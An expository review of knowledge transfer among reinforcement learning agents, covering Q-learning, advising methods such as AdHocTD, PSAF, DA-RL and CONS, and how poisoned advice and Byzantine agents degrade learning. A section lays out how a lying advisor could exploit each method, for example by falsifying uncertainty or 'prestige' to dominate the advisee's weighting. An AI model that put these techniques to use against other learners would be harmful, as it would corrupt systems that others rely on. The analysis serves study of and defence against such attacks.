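# Knowledge transfer between reinforcement learning agents when some of the advice is poisoned

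## Background: agents that learn by trial and error and take advice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number that scores the result, and comes to favor actions that score well. Such agents have learned to play board and video games, control robots and plan treatment for chronic illnesses. They learn slowly, though, and one remedy is to let them use what other agents have already learned. An agent that accepts advice will also accept mistaken and sometimes deliberately false advice, unless its designer gives it a way to detect it.

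Most of the direct evidence on that problem comes from small simulated worlds. In *A Survey on Transfer Learning for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Da Silva and Costa (2019) found that the field was still struggling to reach real applications and that researchers validated many of their methods on toy problems. Toy problems also make it easiest to see how the methods work.

### A grid world with four moves

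The agent starts at S and has to reach G:

```
S  .  .  .
.  .  .  .
.  .  .  .
.  A  B  G
```

Each cell is a *state*. In every state the agent can take four *actions*: north, south, east and west. Walking into the outer wall leaves it where it was. Each move earns a *reward* of −1, except the move into G, which earns +10 and ends the attempt, or *episode*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, so here it can be drawn as an arrow in every cell.

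The *discount factor*, γ, sets the weight given to future rewards. A reward that arrives k moves later is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. The shortest route from S takes six moves. With γ = 0.9, the +10 at its end is worth about 5.9 at the start, and subtracting the discounted penalties for the five earlier moves leaves a total of about 1.8 for the route.

The agent begins without a map or any knowledge of the rewards. It can still find good arrows by keeping a table of Q-values. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is its estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. This grid needs 64 of them, four per cell. The Q-learning algorithm corrects one entry after every move:

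$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the agent's new state, and the "max" term is the highest value currently in the table for s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight new evidence gets relative to the old estimate.

Suppose the agent stands at A and moves east to B. Its entry for that move is still 0, α is 0.5, and earlier episodes have taught it that moving east from B is worth 10. The new entry is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 10) = 4. Repeating the move raises the entry to 6, then to 7, closing half of the remaining gap to the true value of 8 each time. Q-learning updates each estimate using other estimates, in this case the table's entry for B, so a false number in one cell spreads to its neighbours.

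An agent that always took the move that looked best would never find out about the others. Designers therefore make it explore, for instance by choosing a random move one time in ten.

### How fast an agent settles, and on what

Learning *converges* when the Q-values close in on fixed numbers. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the algorithm converges with probability 1 to the optimal values, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and stores its values in a table. The rewards must also stay within bounds, and the learning rate has to shrink on a suitable schedule, slowly enough to overcome early errors and fast enough for random noise to average out. (A constant rate of one half works in this grid only because nothing in it is random.)

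The theorem holds whatever numbers the table starts with. False values loaded once before learning begins can therefore delay an agent that meets these conditions, but they cannot change the values it converges to. This guarantee does not cover false values that keep arriving during learning, since each can undo a correction the agent has just made from experience. The theorem also puts no limit on how long convergence takes, and it does not cover agents that store their values in a neural network.

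An agent that learns quickly can easily settle on a worse route than a slower one. A common measure of performance is steps to goal, the average number of moves the agents need to finish the task, where lower is better. Say one learner settles after 50 episodes on an eight-move route from S, while another takes 200 episodes to settle on the six-move route. The quick learner will probably get down to ten moves first, but it never gets down to seven. In *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) make the same point about "time to threshold" in general, that a threshold near the optimum tests mastery while an easier one tests how quickly the learner adapts.

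Papers define "transfer ratio" differently. Zhu and colleagues define it as final performance with outside help divided by final performance without it. Da Silva and Costa define it as the ratio of total rewards over all of training, which mixes learning speed with final performance. Anyone comparing two published ratios has to check which definition each paper used.

### Several agents in one world

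If a second agent is added to the grid and the two cannot share a cell, the result of moving east depends on what the other agent does. The standard model is a *stochastic game*, in which the next state and every agent's reward depend on the combined actions of all agents. While the second agent is learning, its behaviour keeps changing, so the effects of the first agent's actions change too, and the guarantee that Watkins and Dayan proved no longer applies. Da Silva and Costa note that when agents have different rewards, an optimal policy is not even clearly defined, because one agent may hamper another, knowingly or not.

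If agents share a single reward, a central controller could in principle make all their decisions using one table, but that table grows very fast as agents are added. In this grid, it needs 64 entries for one agent, 4,096 for two, and 262,144 for three.

In some systems, each agent practises on its own copy of the task and interacts with the others only through messages. One agent can therefore harm another only through those messages.

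A lone agent wastes most of its early effort. In its first episode it wanders until it reaches G, which teaches it only the value of the last move. The value of the goal then spreads back toward S by roughly one cell per episode. Another agent that already knew the grid could spare the learner nearly all of this effort by naming six moves. Realistic tasks have far more states, and their rewards are often rare. *Agents Teaching Agents* (Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues, 2020) points out that exploration can also damage a physical robot.

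### Transfer and advice

Transfer is the use of knowledge from outside the learner's own experience of its current task. Zhu and colleagues formally define it as seeking the best policy for a target task using both information gathered in that task and information from one or more source tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case with no outside information. In the simplest case with outside information, one agent passes knowledge to another in the same task. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this "inter-agent transfer" and uses "intra-agent transfer" for the reuse of knowledge from different domains.

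The agent that gives knowledge is the *advisor* and the agent that receives it is the *advisee*, though many papers call them teacher and student. *Advice* is anything one agent sends to change another's learning, whether a recommended action, some Q-values, recorded experience or the parameters of a neural network. Da Silva and colleagues use a narrower term, "instruction", for information that a teacher sends to help the learner learn faster and prepares without detailed knowledge of the learner's internals. This definition excludes copied parameters. Read strictly, it also excludes all hostile messages, which makes it awkward for studying attacks, although they list malicious instructions from a compromised agent among the challenges that earlier work had neglected or only partly addressed.

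An advisor does not have to be an expert. In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents advise each other while all of them are still learning. One agent asks for help, another suggests an action, and the first takes that action instead of the one it had chosen. Such advice will sometimes be wrong even when no agent is malicious.

Transfer that leaves the learner worse off than learning alone is *negative transfer*, whether or not anyone meant harm. Measuring it takes two runs of the same learner, one with outside knowledge and one from scratch. *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning* (2023) writes the difference as

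$$\tau_t = \rho_t^{i} - \rho_t^{b}$$

where $\rho_t^{i}$ is performance with transfer at evaluation episode t and $\rho_t^{b}$ is performance from scratch. A value below zero means negative transfer at that moment in training. (With steps to goal as the measure, the sign reverses.) One early reading is weak evidence, because some advice pays off late. The thesis *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expects shared experience to take effect later than recommended actions do, and it measures final improvement separately from performance after a fixed number of episodes. It also counts the amount of advice sent, since a small gain may not justify heavy communication.

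### Poisoned advice and Byzantine agents

*Poisoned advice* is advice that someone has deliberately altered, at the sender or in transit, to damage or steer the advisee's learning. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared it with honest but poor advice in a 20 × 20 grid. The honest advice pointed to an easier, less rewarding goal, which the learner reached relatively quickly. The adversarial advice offered a bonus of 0.1 for moving west or north, the exact opposite of the good advice, and following it led to large negative rewards. Agents using the paper's own methods quickly learned to ignore the adversarial advice, which was probably easy to handle because it was always wrong.

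Some pieces of poisoned advice last much longer than others, and an example on the four-by-four grid shows why. The agent's table is already correct, α is 0.5, and the agent makes one move in ten at random. An advisor then overwrites a single entry in the table.

- The entry for walking south into the wall at B becomes 100. The agent walks into the wall, loses a point, lowers the entry slightly and tries again. Random moves aside, 34 bumps bring the entry below 10 and the agent turns east to the goal. It has wasted most of one episode, and later visits clear up whatever leaked into neighbouring cells.
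- The entry for moving east from B, straight into the goal, becomes −100. The agent now goes round by the north, a detour worth 6.2, and moves east from B only when a random move happens to send it that way, about once in 40 visits. The entry needs five such accidents to climb back above 6.2. That is some 200 visits to B.

When bad advice overstates the reward for an action, the agent keeps trying that action and learns that the advice is wrong. An agent wrongly warned against an action avoids it and so doesn't see the evidence that would correct the advice, which is why exploration matters most when advice says to avoid something.

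The harshest common assumption about a bad advisor is that it may send anything. *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning* (2021) defines such a *Byzantine agent* as one that can ignore the prescribed algorithm and send conflicting or incorrect values to different neighbours at every step. In QD-learning, networked agents learn from their own rewards while pulling their Q-values toward those of their neighbours. The paper proves that one adversarial agent in a connected network running plain QD-learning can stop the others from learning the optimal values and policy.

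Attackers can also corrupt the link between two honest agents, which is called an *edge attack*. Lee and Panagou (2026) report in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* that earlier defences typically guarantee convergence only to near-optimal values or need restrictive assumptions, so agents can converge without finding the best policy. Their algorithm provably reaches the optimal values despite edge attacks if the network's links satisfy a certain condition.

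The *attacker share* is the fraction of agents that are malicious, and a small one can do a lot of damage. In *Ubiquitous Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge* (2020), agents learned the video games Pong and Breakout together, and one Byzantine agent in a group of 16 (6.25%) stopped the system from reaching a working policy. The Byzantine agents there acted wrongly but not deliberately, so the result concerns faults more than malice. How often actions were corrupted also mattered. In one game, the system still converged, a little unsteadily, with 10% of actions corrupted but failed at 20%, while in the other it failed at 10%. An attacker share is also hard to interpret without knowing which agents advise which, since one attacker in 16 supplies all the advice to an agent that consults only that attacker.

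### Attacks of other kinds

Other attacks target different parts of the Q-learning update. Corrupted rewards change r, as when the agent receives +5 for bumping into a wall. Corrupted observations change s or s′. For example, if the agent is at B but its sensor reads A, the correction goes into the wrong row of the table. An attacker can also wait until learning is over and look for situations that the finished policy handles badly, perhaps by sending in an opponent whose moves are unlike any in training. This leaves the table unchanged.

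Poisoned advice alone does not corrupt the agent's rewards or observations, so the agent can test the advice against its own experience, though this takes time. An agent with corrupted rewards can't rely on them for this test. The distinction is less clear when advice arrives as a bonus reward, as in the 20 × 20 grid. The agent's safety then depends on being able to tell the bonus from the environment's own reward and switch the bonus off.

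### Differential privacy

Differential privacy means adding calibrated random noise so that an output reveals little about any single input. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set of outputs O,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O]$$

Someone who sees the output can hardly tell whether any one record was in the data. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, changing one record can raise the probability of an output by at most about 10.5%, while at ε = 1 the change can multiply that probability by up to about 2.7.

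An advisor can add such noise to its Q-values before sending them, so that the advisee learns little about any single experience behind them. An advisee can use the same inequality as a defence by adding noise when it combines reports, because one poisoned report can then shift the probabilities of the result only slightly. This protection weakens with more poisoned reports, as $k$ of them loosen the bound from $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Noise can also help an attacker, because a false Q-value is hard to detect if it stays within the usual spread of noisy honest values.

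## Choosing what agents share and when they ask

Agents can share recommended actions, Q-values, recorded experience or model parameters. Each reaches the learner at a different point, so the choice affects how much an honest message can help and how long a false one does damage.

### What one message can carry

A recommended action is the smallest message. The advisee describes its state and gets back a single choice, such as a direction on the grid. It makes that move instead of its own and then learns from the reward as usual. A false recommendation on the grid wastes a move or two, but it teaches the agent nothing false, because the reward still comes from the environment. (Where moves are irreversible, as for a robot beside a ledge, one false recommendation can be enough.)

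The error spreads a little further in some learners. Several experiments below use SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates each entry with the value of the action the agent takes next, instead of the best one available. Suppose an agent with a correct table and α = 0.5 moves from A to B, then follows false advice to walk into the wall, which is worth 8, instead of moving to the goal, which is worth 10. The agent's entry for moving east from A drops from 8 to 7.1, and each later visit without bad advice halves the error.

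Honest advice also loses its effect quickly. In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) point out that a student in a noisy environment may not master an action after performing it only once. Their agents, which can reuse earlier advice, significantly outperformed agents that could not. Reuse would also let an agent follow one false recommendation several times.

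In *A Q-values Sharing Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning under Budget Constraint*, Zhu, Leung and colleagues (2020) argue that a received Q-value can change a student's policy directly, whereas performing an advised action does not in itself change it. The student can average the received value with its own, weight the two, or replace its own, as it does in their method, the partaker-sharer advising framework (PSAF). Each reply contains an action, its Q-value and the advisor's confidence.

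Replacement lets a false value persist for many visits. The false −100 at B in the earlier example lasted about 200 visits at α = 0.5. At α = 0.1, the learning rate in the PSAF experiments, the agent would need 32 lucky random moves to undo it, which would take about 1,280 visits.

Each record of experience lists a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The advisee trains on the record as though it had taken the step itself, so a false record acts like a corrupted reward or observation for that update. If a false record lists a reward of −100 for moving from B into the goal, one update at α = 0.5 lowers a correct entry from 10 to −45.

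Many learners with neural networks also keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which they repeatedly draw training examples. They can train on a false record many times before newer records replace it. Prioritised replay, a common variant, draws surprising records more often, and false ones are likely to be surprising.

False model parameters can do the widest damage, because an agent that copies another's network changes its behavior in every state at once and cannot tell from the weights how they will make it act. Some methods limit this exposure. In *Parallel Knowledge Transfer in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liang and Li, 2020), advisors send encoded parameters and an encoded history of their learning. The advisee weights the advisors, blends their parameters into a temporary policy and takes one action from it. False parameters therefore affect one step at a time, much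 as a false recommendation would.

The amount of data agents send is easy to compare in Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. Castagna and Dusparic used it in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the 2023 paper behind the thesis of the same name. A Cart-Pole state is four numbers and a recommended action is one. A record of experience labelled with the sender's uncertainty is 11 numbers, while the whole network has about 9,100 parameters. The largest batch in the experiments, 5,000 records, is therefore 55,000 numbers, about six times the size of the network. Sharing experience sends less data than sharing the network only when the batches are small.

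### Spending a limited budget

An advice budget limits how often an agent may ask for or give advice. Torrey and Taylor introduced it in *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), for a trained teacher who watches a student and can interrupt at any step. Their teacher saves its advice for important states, and it measures importance by the spread of its own Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

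With a finished table for the grid, the spread is 3.8 at B, next to the goal, and about 1.2 at S, the start. A teacher with a threshold of 2 would give advice at B but not at S. The student follows any advice it receives. In a refinement, the teacher gives advice only when the student is about to make a mistake, which saves budget but requires the student to announce each intended move.

This rule needs a teacher whose Q-values are already good. Da Silva, Glatt and Costa (2017), in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, removed that requirement. In their method, AdHocTD, all the agents learn together, and any of them can advise any other for a single step. An agent that has visited state s a total of n(s) times broadcasts a request with probability

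$$P_{ask}(s) = (1+v_a)^{-\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

and an agent that hears the request answers with probability

$$P_{give}(s) = 1-(1+v_g)^{-\sqrt{n(s)}\,I(s)}$$

where n(s) and I(s) are now the answering agent's own visit count and spread. The constants $v_a$ and $v_g$ set how fast the probabilities change. With $v_a$ = 0.5, the value in the experiments, an agent always asks in a state it has never visited, asks 44% of the time after four visits, and asks less than 2% of the time after a hundred. If several agents answer, it takes a majority vote. Each agent has one budget for asking and another for giving.

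The give rule has a weakness even when all agents are honest, because the spread depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten makes every agent readier to answer, although none of them knows more. Anyone who moves AdHocTD to a new task will probably have to choose $v_g$ again.

The test was Half Field Offense, a simplified robot soccer game. Three learners tried to score against a goalkeeper that ran the program of the 2012 RoboCup champions. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and results were averaged over 50 runs. From about episode 1,400 to the end, AdHocTD agents scored significantly more often than agents without advice. They used less than 40% of a budget of 1,000 messages.

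When every agent was a beginner, Torrey and Taylor's rule used up its budget between roughly episodes 100 and 750, and its agents did significantly worse during that stretch than agents learning alone. Sharing records of successful episodes used up the budget within 80 episodes and helped only between episodes 600 and 800.

### Does the content matter, or the timing?

PSAF keeps AdHocTD's rule for asking but changes both the reply and the rule for answering. The advisee broadcasts its state along with the number of times it has updated each Q-value there. Another agent replies only if

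$$m_j \cdot \frac{I_j(s)}{I_j(s)+1} > m_i$$

where $m_j$ is the number of updates behind the advisor's best Q-value, $m_i$ is the advisee's count for the same action, and $I_j(s)$ is the advisor's spread. At B, where the spread is 3.8, the fraction is 0.79. An advisor with 20 updates would answer an advisee with 15 but not one with 16.

Zhu, Leung and colleagues also built a hybrid that sends Q-values but keeps both of AdHocTD's timing rules, which helps separate the effect of sending Q-values from that of changing the timing rules. They compared the hybrid, AdHocTD and PSAF with independent learners in a pursuit game, robot soccer and a 6 × 6 grid where two agents must cover two landmarks. In the pursuit game, four predators had to surround one prey. With an unlimited budget, the hybrid caught the prey in significantly fewer steps than AdHocTD and gradually approached PSAF's performance,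 so most of the gain in this game seems to come from sending Q-values.

Timing mattered more once messages were scarce. In soccer with a budget of 150, AdHocTD and the hybrid both ran out before episode 2,000 and finished significantly behind PSAF, whose players needed only about 125 Q-values each over 10,000 episodes. In the landmark game with a budget of 1,500, AdHocTD and the hybrid did significantly worse than agents that never communicated, while PSAF did better than all three.

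PSAF is therefore the strongest of the three when all agents are honest and have the same task. Its agents copy teammates' Q-values into their own tables, which works only if the agents are interchangeable, with the same rewards and the same best policy. AdHocTD also needs compatible rewards and actions, but its agents can use different learning algorithms and represent the task differently.

### Learning when to advise

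Agents can also learn when to ask for and give advice. *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* introduces LeCTR (Learning to Coordinate and Teach Reinforcement), in which each agent trains two extra policies. The agent uses one to decide whether to ask for advice, based on its observation and Q-values. It uses the other to decide whether to recommend an action to another agent, and which one, based on both agents' Q-values. The recommended action may be one the advisor would not take itself, such as an exploratory move.

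Training alternates between two phases. The agents first learn the task from scratch with the current advising policies, and then they improve those policies according to how much the advice helped. The hard part was choosing the reward for advising. When advisors earned the task reward, they learned to tell students the best action at every step. The team scored well as long as the advice kept coming, but the students had learned little and performed poorly without it. The final version gives the advisor a reward of 1 when the student's own estimate of value passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

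The three test games, each with two agents, were a repeated choice between two actions, a hallway, and a 17 × 5 room where the agents had to reach opposite goals. The figures below are areas under the learning curve, which are larger when agents learn faster or perform better at the end of training.

| Method | Repeated game | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 272 | 36 | 22 |
| Torrey and Taylor's importance rule, with expert teammates | 45 | 39 | 48 |
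| AdHocTD | 184 | 26 | 26 |
| LeCTR | 443 | 71 | 79 |

AdHocTD did no better than learning without advice in two of the three games, though its runs varied widely (184 ± 189 in the repeated game). Taken with the landmark game, this makes its success in robot soccer look specific to that task. LeCTR did best in all three games, but its figures leave out the training needed to learn to advise. The agents had to relearn the hallway task for roughly four to six rounds before their advising policies settled.

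That effort is worthwhile only if the policies can be reused. In one test, advising policies from an earlier version of the room, without further training, raised the area from 24 to 68 in a mirrored version. But LeCTR handles only two agents and trains their advising policies centrally, so it suits a team with a single owner better than a network of agents whose owners don't know each other.

### When no one has been in quite this state

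Visit counts stop being useful in large tasks, where an agent may never see the same state twice. *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) lets agents use advice from one state in a slightly different one. Its method, DA-RL, describes a state as a list of numbers and treats two states as neighbors if the differences between their entries add up to at most 1. For example, a search-and-rescue robot sees the eight cells around it, with 0 for an empty cell and 1 for an obstacle, so two views that differ by one obstacle are neighbors.

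An agent that decides to ask for advice first looks for a neighboring state in its own table, which uses none of its budget. If it finds none, it broadcasts a request. An advisor may answer only if it has visited the state, or a neighbor of it, at least as often as the advisee has visited the state. It is more likely to answer if it has more visits and more budget left. Each agent has one budget for both asking for and giving advice, as a wireless sensor would have one battery for both. DA-RL agents don't ask during their first few visits to a state, to save budget, whereas AdHocTD agents are most likely to ask then.

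The reply is a full list of Q-values for the state. If it comes from a neighboring state, the advisee adds random noise to each value, drawn from a Laplace distribution of scale ΔQ/ε. ΔQ is an estimate of how much Q-values can differ between neighbors, and ε is the same parameter as in differential privacy. In the rescue task, rewards ranged from −5 to 10 and the learning rate was 0.2, so ΔQ was 0.2 × 15 = 3. The advisee then uses the noisy values to adjust its probabilities of choosing each action, without changing its Q-table. A single false reply can still affect later steps, because the altered probabilities remain until updates based on the agent's own Q-values correct them.

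The noise probably doesn't help honest agents. Ye and colleagues present a theorem that the noise raises an agent's average reward with high probability, but Laplace noise is symmetric around zero, so it lowers the average as often as it raises it. The bound in the theorem is also positive only when the stated probability is below one half. Any gain more plausibly comes from agents being able to use more of each other's experience.

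On rescue maps larger than 18 × 12 cells, DA-RL agents needed up to 20% fewer steps than plain learners and up to 10% fewer than AdHocTD agents. On smaller maps the differences were slight. In the complex version of a simulation of factories passing work to each other, DA-RL converged after about 500 iterations, compared with 600 for AdHocTD and 900 without advice. In the simple version all three took about 200. AdHocTD sends actions and DA-RL sends Q-values, so part of DA-RL's advantage over AdHocTD may come from the content of the messages, as it did with PSAF.

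*Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019) uses another substitute for counting, random network distillation, to measure how familiar a state is. Each agent holds a fixed random neural network and trains a second one to imitate its output. The imitation is poor in unfamiliar states and improves with practice, so a large error suggests that the agent should ask for advice. RCMP (Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice), a 2020 method, instead gives the learner several output heads and has it ask an expert when the heads' outputs differ.

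The uncertainty threshold at which an agent should ask for advice is hard to set. When Castagna and Dusparic rebuilt RCMP with five heads for Cart-Pole, which has two actions, the uncertainty could take only three values. In a pursuit game, agents with a lower threshold received guidance for longer and performed significantly worse at the end.

### Sharing experience without an expert

EF-OnTL, the method those experiments were meant to test, picks one agent as the source every few hundred episodes, without using a threshold or requests. The source is either the agent with the lowest average uncertainty or the one with the best recent rewards, and each of the other agents takes a batch of its records. In the pursuit game, the most effective filter favored records with the largest gap between the receiver's uncertainty and the sender's. The uncertainty estimate covers the whole record, including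 the action and the reward, so an agent can be familiar with a state and still be uncertain about one action there.

The gains depended heavily on the task:

- In Cart-Pole all methods performed about equally, and EF-OnTL sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.
- In the pursuit game it roughly matched the advice-based methods, and batches of 500 records did about as well as batches of 5,000.
- In robot soccer with three attackers and two defenders, its agents scored more than twice as often as agents without transfer over the last 5,000 of 20,000 episodes.

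The soccer result came from batches of only 100 records, which added up to roughly 4,500 per agent over the whole run. The gain was mainly in final performance. RCMP, which had trained experts to consult, was far ahead early on, but it stopped improving around episode 7,000, and EF-OnTL had caught up by the end.

Castagna's 2025 thesis, *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a ride-sharing simulator and again found larger gains in more complex tasks. It also suggests that the benefit of expert advice levels off because a teacher's recommendation may help at first but become outdated as the student improves. Following it then keeps the student from finding something better. The 2013 and 2017 rules now matter mostly as baselines for later methods, and even the newer evidence comes from simulations with a few agents.

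### Taking advice cautiously

*Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ba, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces CONS, a method for handling outdated or mediocre advice among agents that all learn from scratch. An advisor shares the actions it rates best and worst, with the probability it gives each. The advisee shifts its own probabilities part of the way toward those figures. At first it gives nearly all the weight to warnings about the worst action, and later it gives more to recommendations of the best. It then either takes the action that now looks best or explores among the actions left after dropping the least promising. The advice affects only the choice of action, so a single false message does not directly change the Q-network.

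The main test was a mining game in which agents could settle for a second-best option. An agent could pick up stones for 0.3 points a step, or stand at a gold mine for ten steps, losing a point each step, and then collect 30. Gold averages 2 points a step, but a beginner encounters only the losses at first. AdHocTD agents spread their preference for stones to their teammates. CONS agents matched the performance of AdHocTD and independent learners in half the episodes, then surpassed both. They used about 30% as much of the asking budget as AdHocTD agents did.

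Removing the warnings from CONS did more damage than removing the recommendations. This reliance on warnings is a problem when advice may be poisoned, because agents are slowest to correct false warnings. CONS limits the harm by leaving the Q-values unchanged, but an advisor that repeats a false warning can keep steering the agent away from the gold. CONS's caution can also be a drawback when all the agents are honest. Ba and colleagues say that strictly following advice would be better in tasks where the best strategy is obvious, because the extra exploration may slow learning.

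### What the rules take on trust

All of these methods assume cooperative agents. Da Silva, Glatt and Costa state this assumption and leave trust between self-interested agents to future work. Most of the rules also depend on it, because they rely on the advisor to judge or report its own competence. The table lists ways a dishonest advisor could exploit this.

| Method | What the advisee takes on trust | What a lie can achieve |
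|---|---|---|
| AdHocTD | Only confident agents answer | The liar answers every request and gets a vote each time |
| PSAF | The advisor has more updates behind its value | A false value replaces the advisee's own |
| DA-RL | The advice belongs to the state on its label | A claimed exact match gets first choice and escapes the noise |
| EF-OnTL | The source's uncertainty or recent rewards | One liar becomes the only source for everyone else |
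| CONS | The advisor's stated "prestige" | The liar takes nearly all the weight |

"Prestige" in CONS is the square root of the advisor's visit count times a measure of how decisive its policy is. An honest advisor with 25 visits and a decisiveness of 0.8 reports 4. The advisee converts the reported values into weights with an exponential formula, so a liar that reports 20 alongside two such advisors gets more than 99.99% of the weight. PSAF has a similar weakness if the advisee picks the reply with the highest stated confidence. In its experiments the advisee picked at random, so a liar that overstated its confidence had no advantage over an honest advisor.

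EF-OnTL is the most vulnerable of these methods to poisoned advice. A malicious agent that reports very low uncertainty is chosen as the source, and the same low values put its false records at the top of each receiver's list. LeCTR has no comparable value to falsify, but its advisors learn to advise by being rewarded for a teammate's progress, and the method has no way to detect an advisor with a different aim.

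A budget gives some protection by capping the number of messages an agent will accept. It doesn't limit the harm each message can do, and false Q-values do much more harm than the same number of false moves. In AdHocTD, the asking budget also shrinks whenever any agent answers, so a malicious agent that answers readily can use up requests that honest agents would have answered later.

The rules for asking are harder to manipulate, because in most of them an agent decides from its own visit count or its own uncertainty. But they lead the agent to ask for help in the states it knows least about, where it has the least experience to check the answer against. The agent can partly compensate by judging advisors on how their earlier advice turned out. In *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), agents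 learned to ignore bad advice this way.

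## Using knowledge from other tasks, domains and language models

Often no available advisor has learned the current task. The designer may instead have a policy from an earlier task, recordings of someone else's attempts, or a language model trained on text about similar problems. Knowledge from these sources can mislead even if nobody has poisoned it, because it may be correct only for a different task. Suppose an agent on the four-by-four grid reuses a policy from a task whose goal was in the top right corner. The policy takes the agent east along the top row, which is half of a shortest route to G, but then keeps it in that corner.

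### Translating one task into another

When two tasks have different states or actions, someone has to decide which ones correspond. Taylor, Stone and Liu (2007), in *Transfer Learning via Inter-Task Mappings for Temporal Difference Learning*, did this by hand with two lists. One, $\chi_X$, pairs each state variable of the new task with the most similar variable of the old task. The other, $\chi_A$, does the same for actions. For a learner with a table, the transfer amounts to filling in the starting values:

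$$Q_{new}(s,a) \leftarrow Q_{old}(\chi_X(s),\,\chi_A(a))$$

The test was Keepaway, a simulated soccer game in which "keepers" hold the ball against "takers". Players first learned with three keepers and two takers, then moved to four against three. The extra keeper adds an action, passing to the third-closest teammate, which the mapping pairs with passing to the second-closest. The table shows how many simulated hours the players needed in the larger game to hold the ball for an average of 11.5 seconds. Each source had 3,000 episodes of training.

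| Source | Hours to threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 30.8 |
| Keepaway, full mapping | 9.1 |
| Keepaway, new pass paired with "hold the ball" | 10.3 |
| Keepaway, new actions and variables left out of the mapping | 12.0 |
| Same game, but with a reward per action instead of per time step | 19.4 |
| "Giveaway", which penalises every moment of possession | 32.9 |

A poor entry in the action mapping delayed learning by about an hour, while reversing the reward eliminated the entire gain. This method therefore depends most on the same behavior earning reward in both tasks. Even the reversed source delayed learning by only 7%, probably because the agent receives its values only once, before learning begins.

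The transferred values made the learning curve steeper but hardly raised its starting point. At the start, new players held the ball for 8.5 seconds and players with 1,000 episodes of source training held it for 8.9 seconds, a difference that was not significant.

The baseline was also weak. Players explored on 1% of moves, and raising this to 5% cut learning time without transfer to 17.6 hours. With 1,000 source episodes, transfer saved 45% of the learning time at 1% exploration but only 27% at 5%.

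### Reusing an old policy for some of the moves

Policy reuse starts with an empty Q-table and lets old policies choose some of the moves. Fernández and Veloso (2006), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, applied it to tasks with the same states, actions and effects of actions, where only the goal differs. At the start of each episode, the agent picks either an old policy from its library or the policy it is learning. If it picks an old policy, that policy chooses the first move, and its chance of choosing falls by 5% with every step, to just under half by step 15 and about a tenth by step 46. The agent's own policy and random exploration choose the other moves, and Q-learning updates the new table after every move.

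The agent picks policy j with probability

$$P(\Pi_j) = \frac{e^{\tau W_j}}{\sum_{p=0}^{n} e^{\tau W_p}}$$

where $W_j$ is the average discounted reward, or gain, from the episodes in which the agent picked policy j, and policy 0 is its own. The number τ starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 per episode, so differences in gain count for more and more.

In a hypothetical example, a library holds one helpful policy with a gain of 0.20 and one harmful policy with a gain of 0.04, both close to what Fernández and Veloso measured. The agent's own policy has a gain of 0.05 after 100 episodes, 0.15 after 400 and 0.30 after 1,000. After 100 episodes, τ is 5, and the exponentials for the helpful, harmful and own policies are $e^{1.0}$ = 2.72, $e^{0.2}$ = 1.22 and $e^{0.25}$ = 1.28. The agent therefore has a 2.72 / 5.22, or 52%, chance of choosing the helpful policy.

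| Episodes completed | τ | Helpful | Harmful | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 100 | 5 | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| 400 | 20 | 71% | 3% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.7% | under 0.001% | 99.3% |

The agent uses the harmful policy in more than a quarter of the first 100 episodes and almost never after that. By episode 1,000, it no longer relies on the helpful policy either.

The experiments used a simulated office of 24 × 21 cells. When the agent always reused a policy for a goal in the same room, its gain passed 0.15 within 100 episodes and settled around 0.2. With a policy for a very different goal, the gain stayed below 0.05, worse than learning from scratch. The selection rule removed most of this harm: with a library of three unsuitable policies, the curve looked much like that of a greedy learner without a library. (The low curve does not prove that the agent learned a bad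 policy. It counts reward during training, and the old policy went on making the opening moves of every episode.)

*Clustering Markov Decision Processes For Continual Transfer* (2013) points out a drawback of this design. The agent switches to Q-learning even if its library already contains the optimal policy. But the switch is useful when a source may be corrupt, because eventually no source controls the agent.

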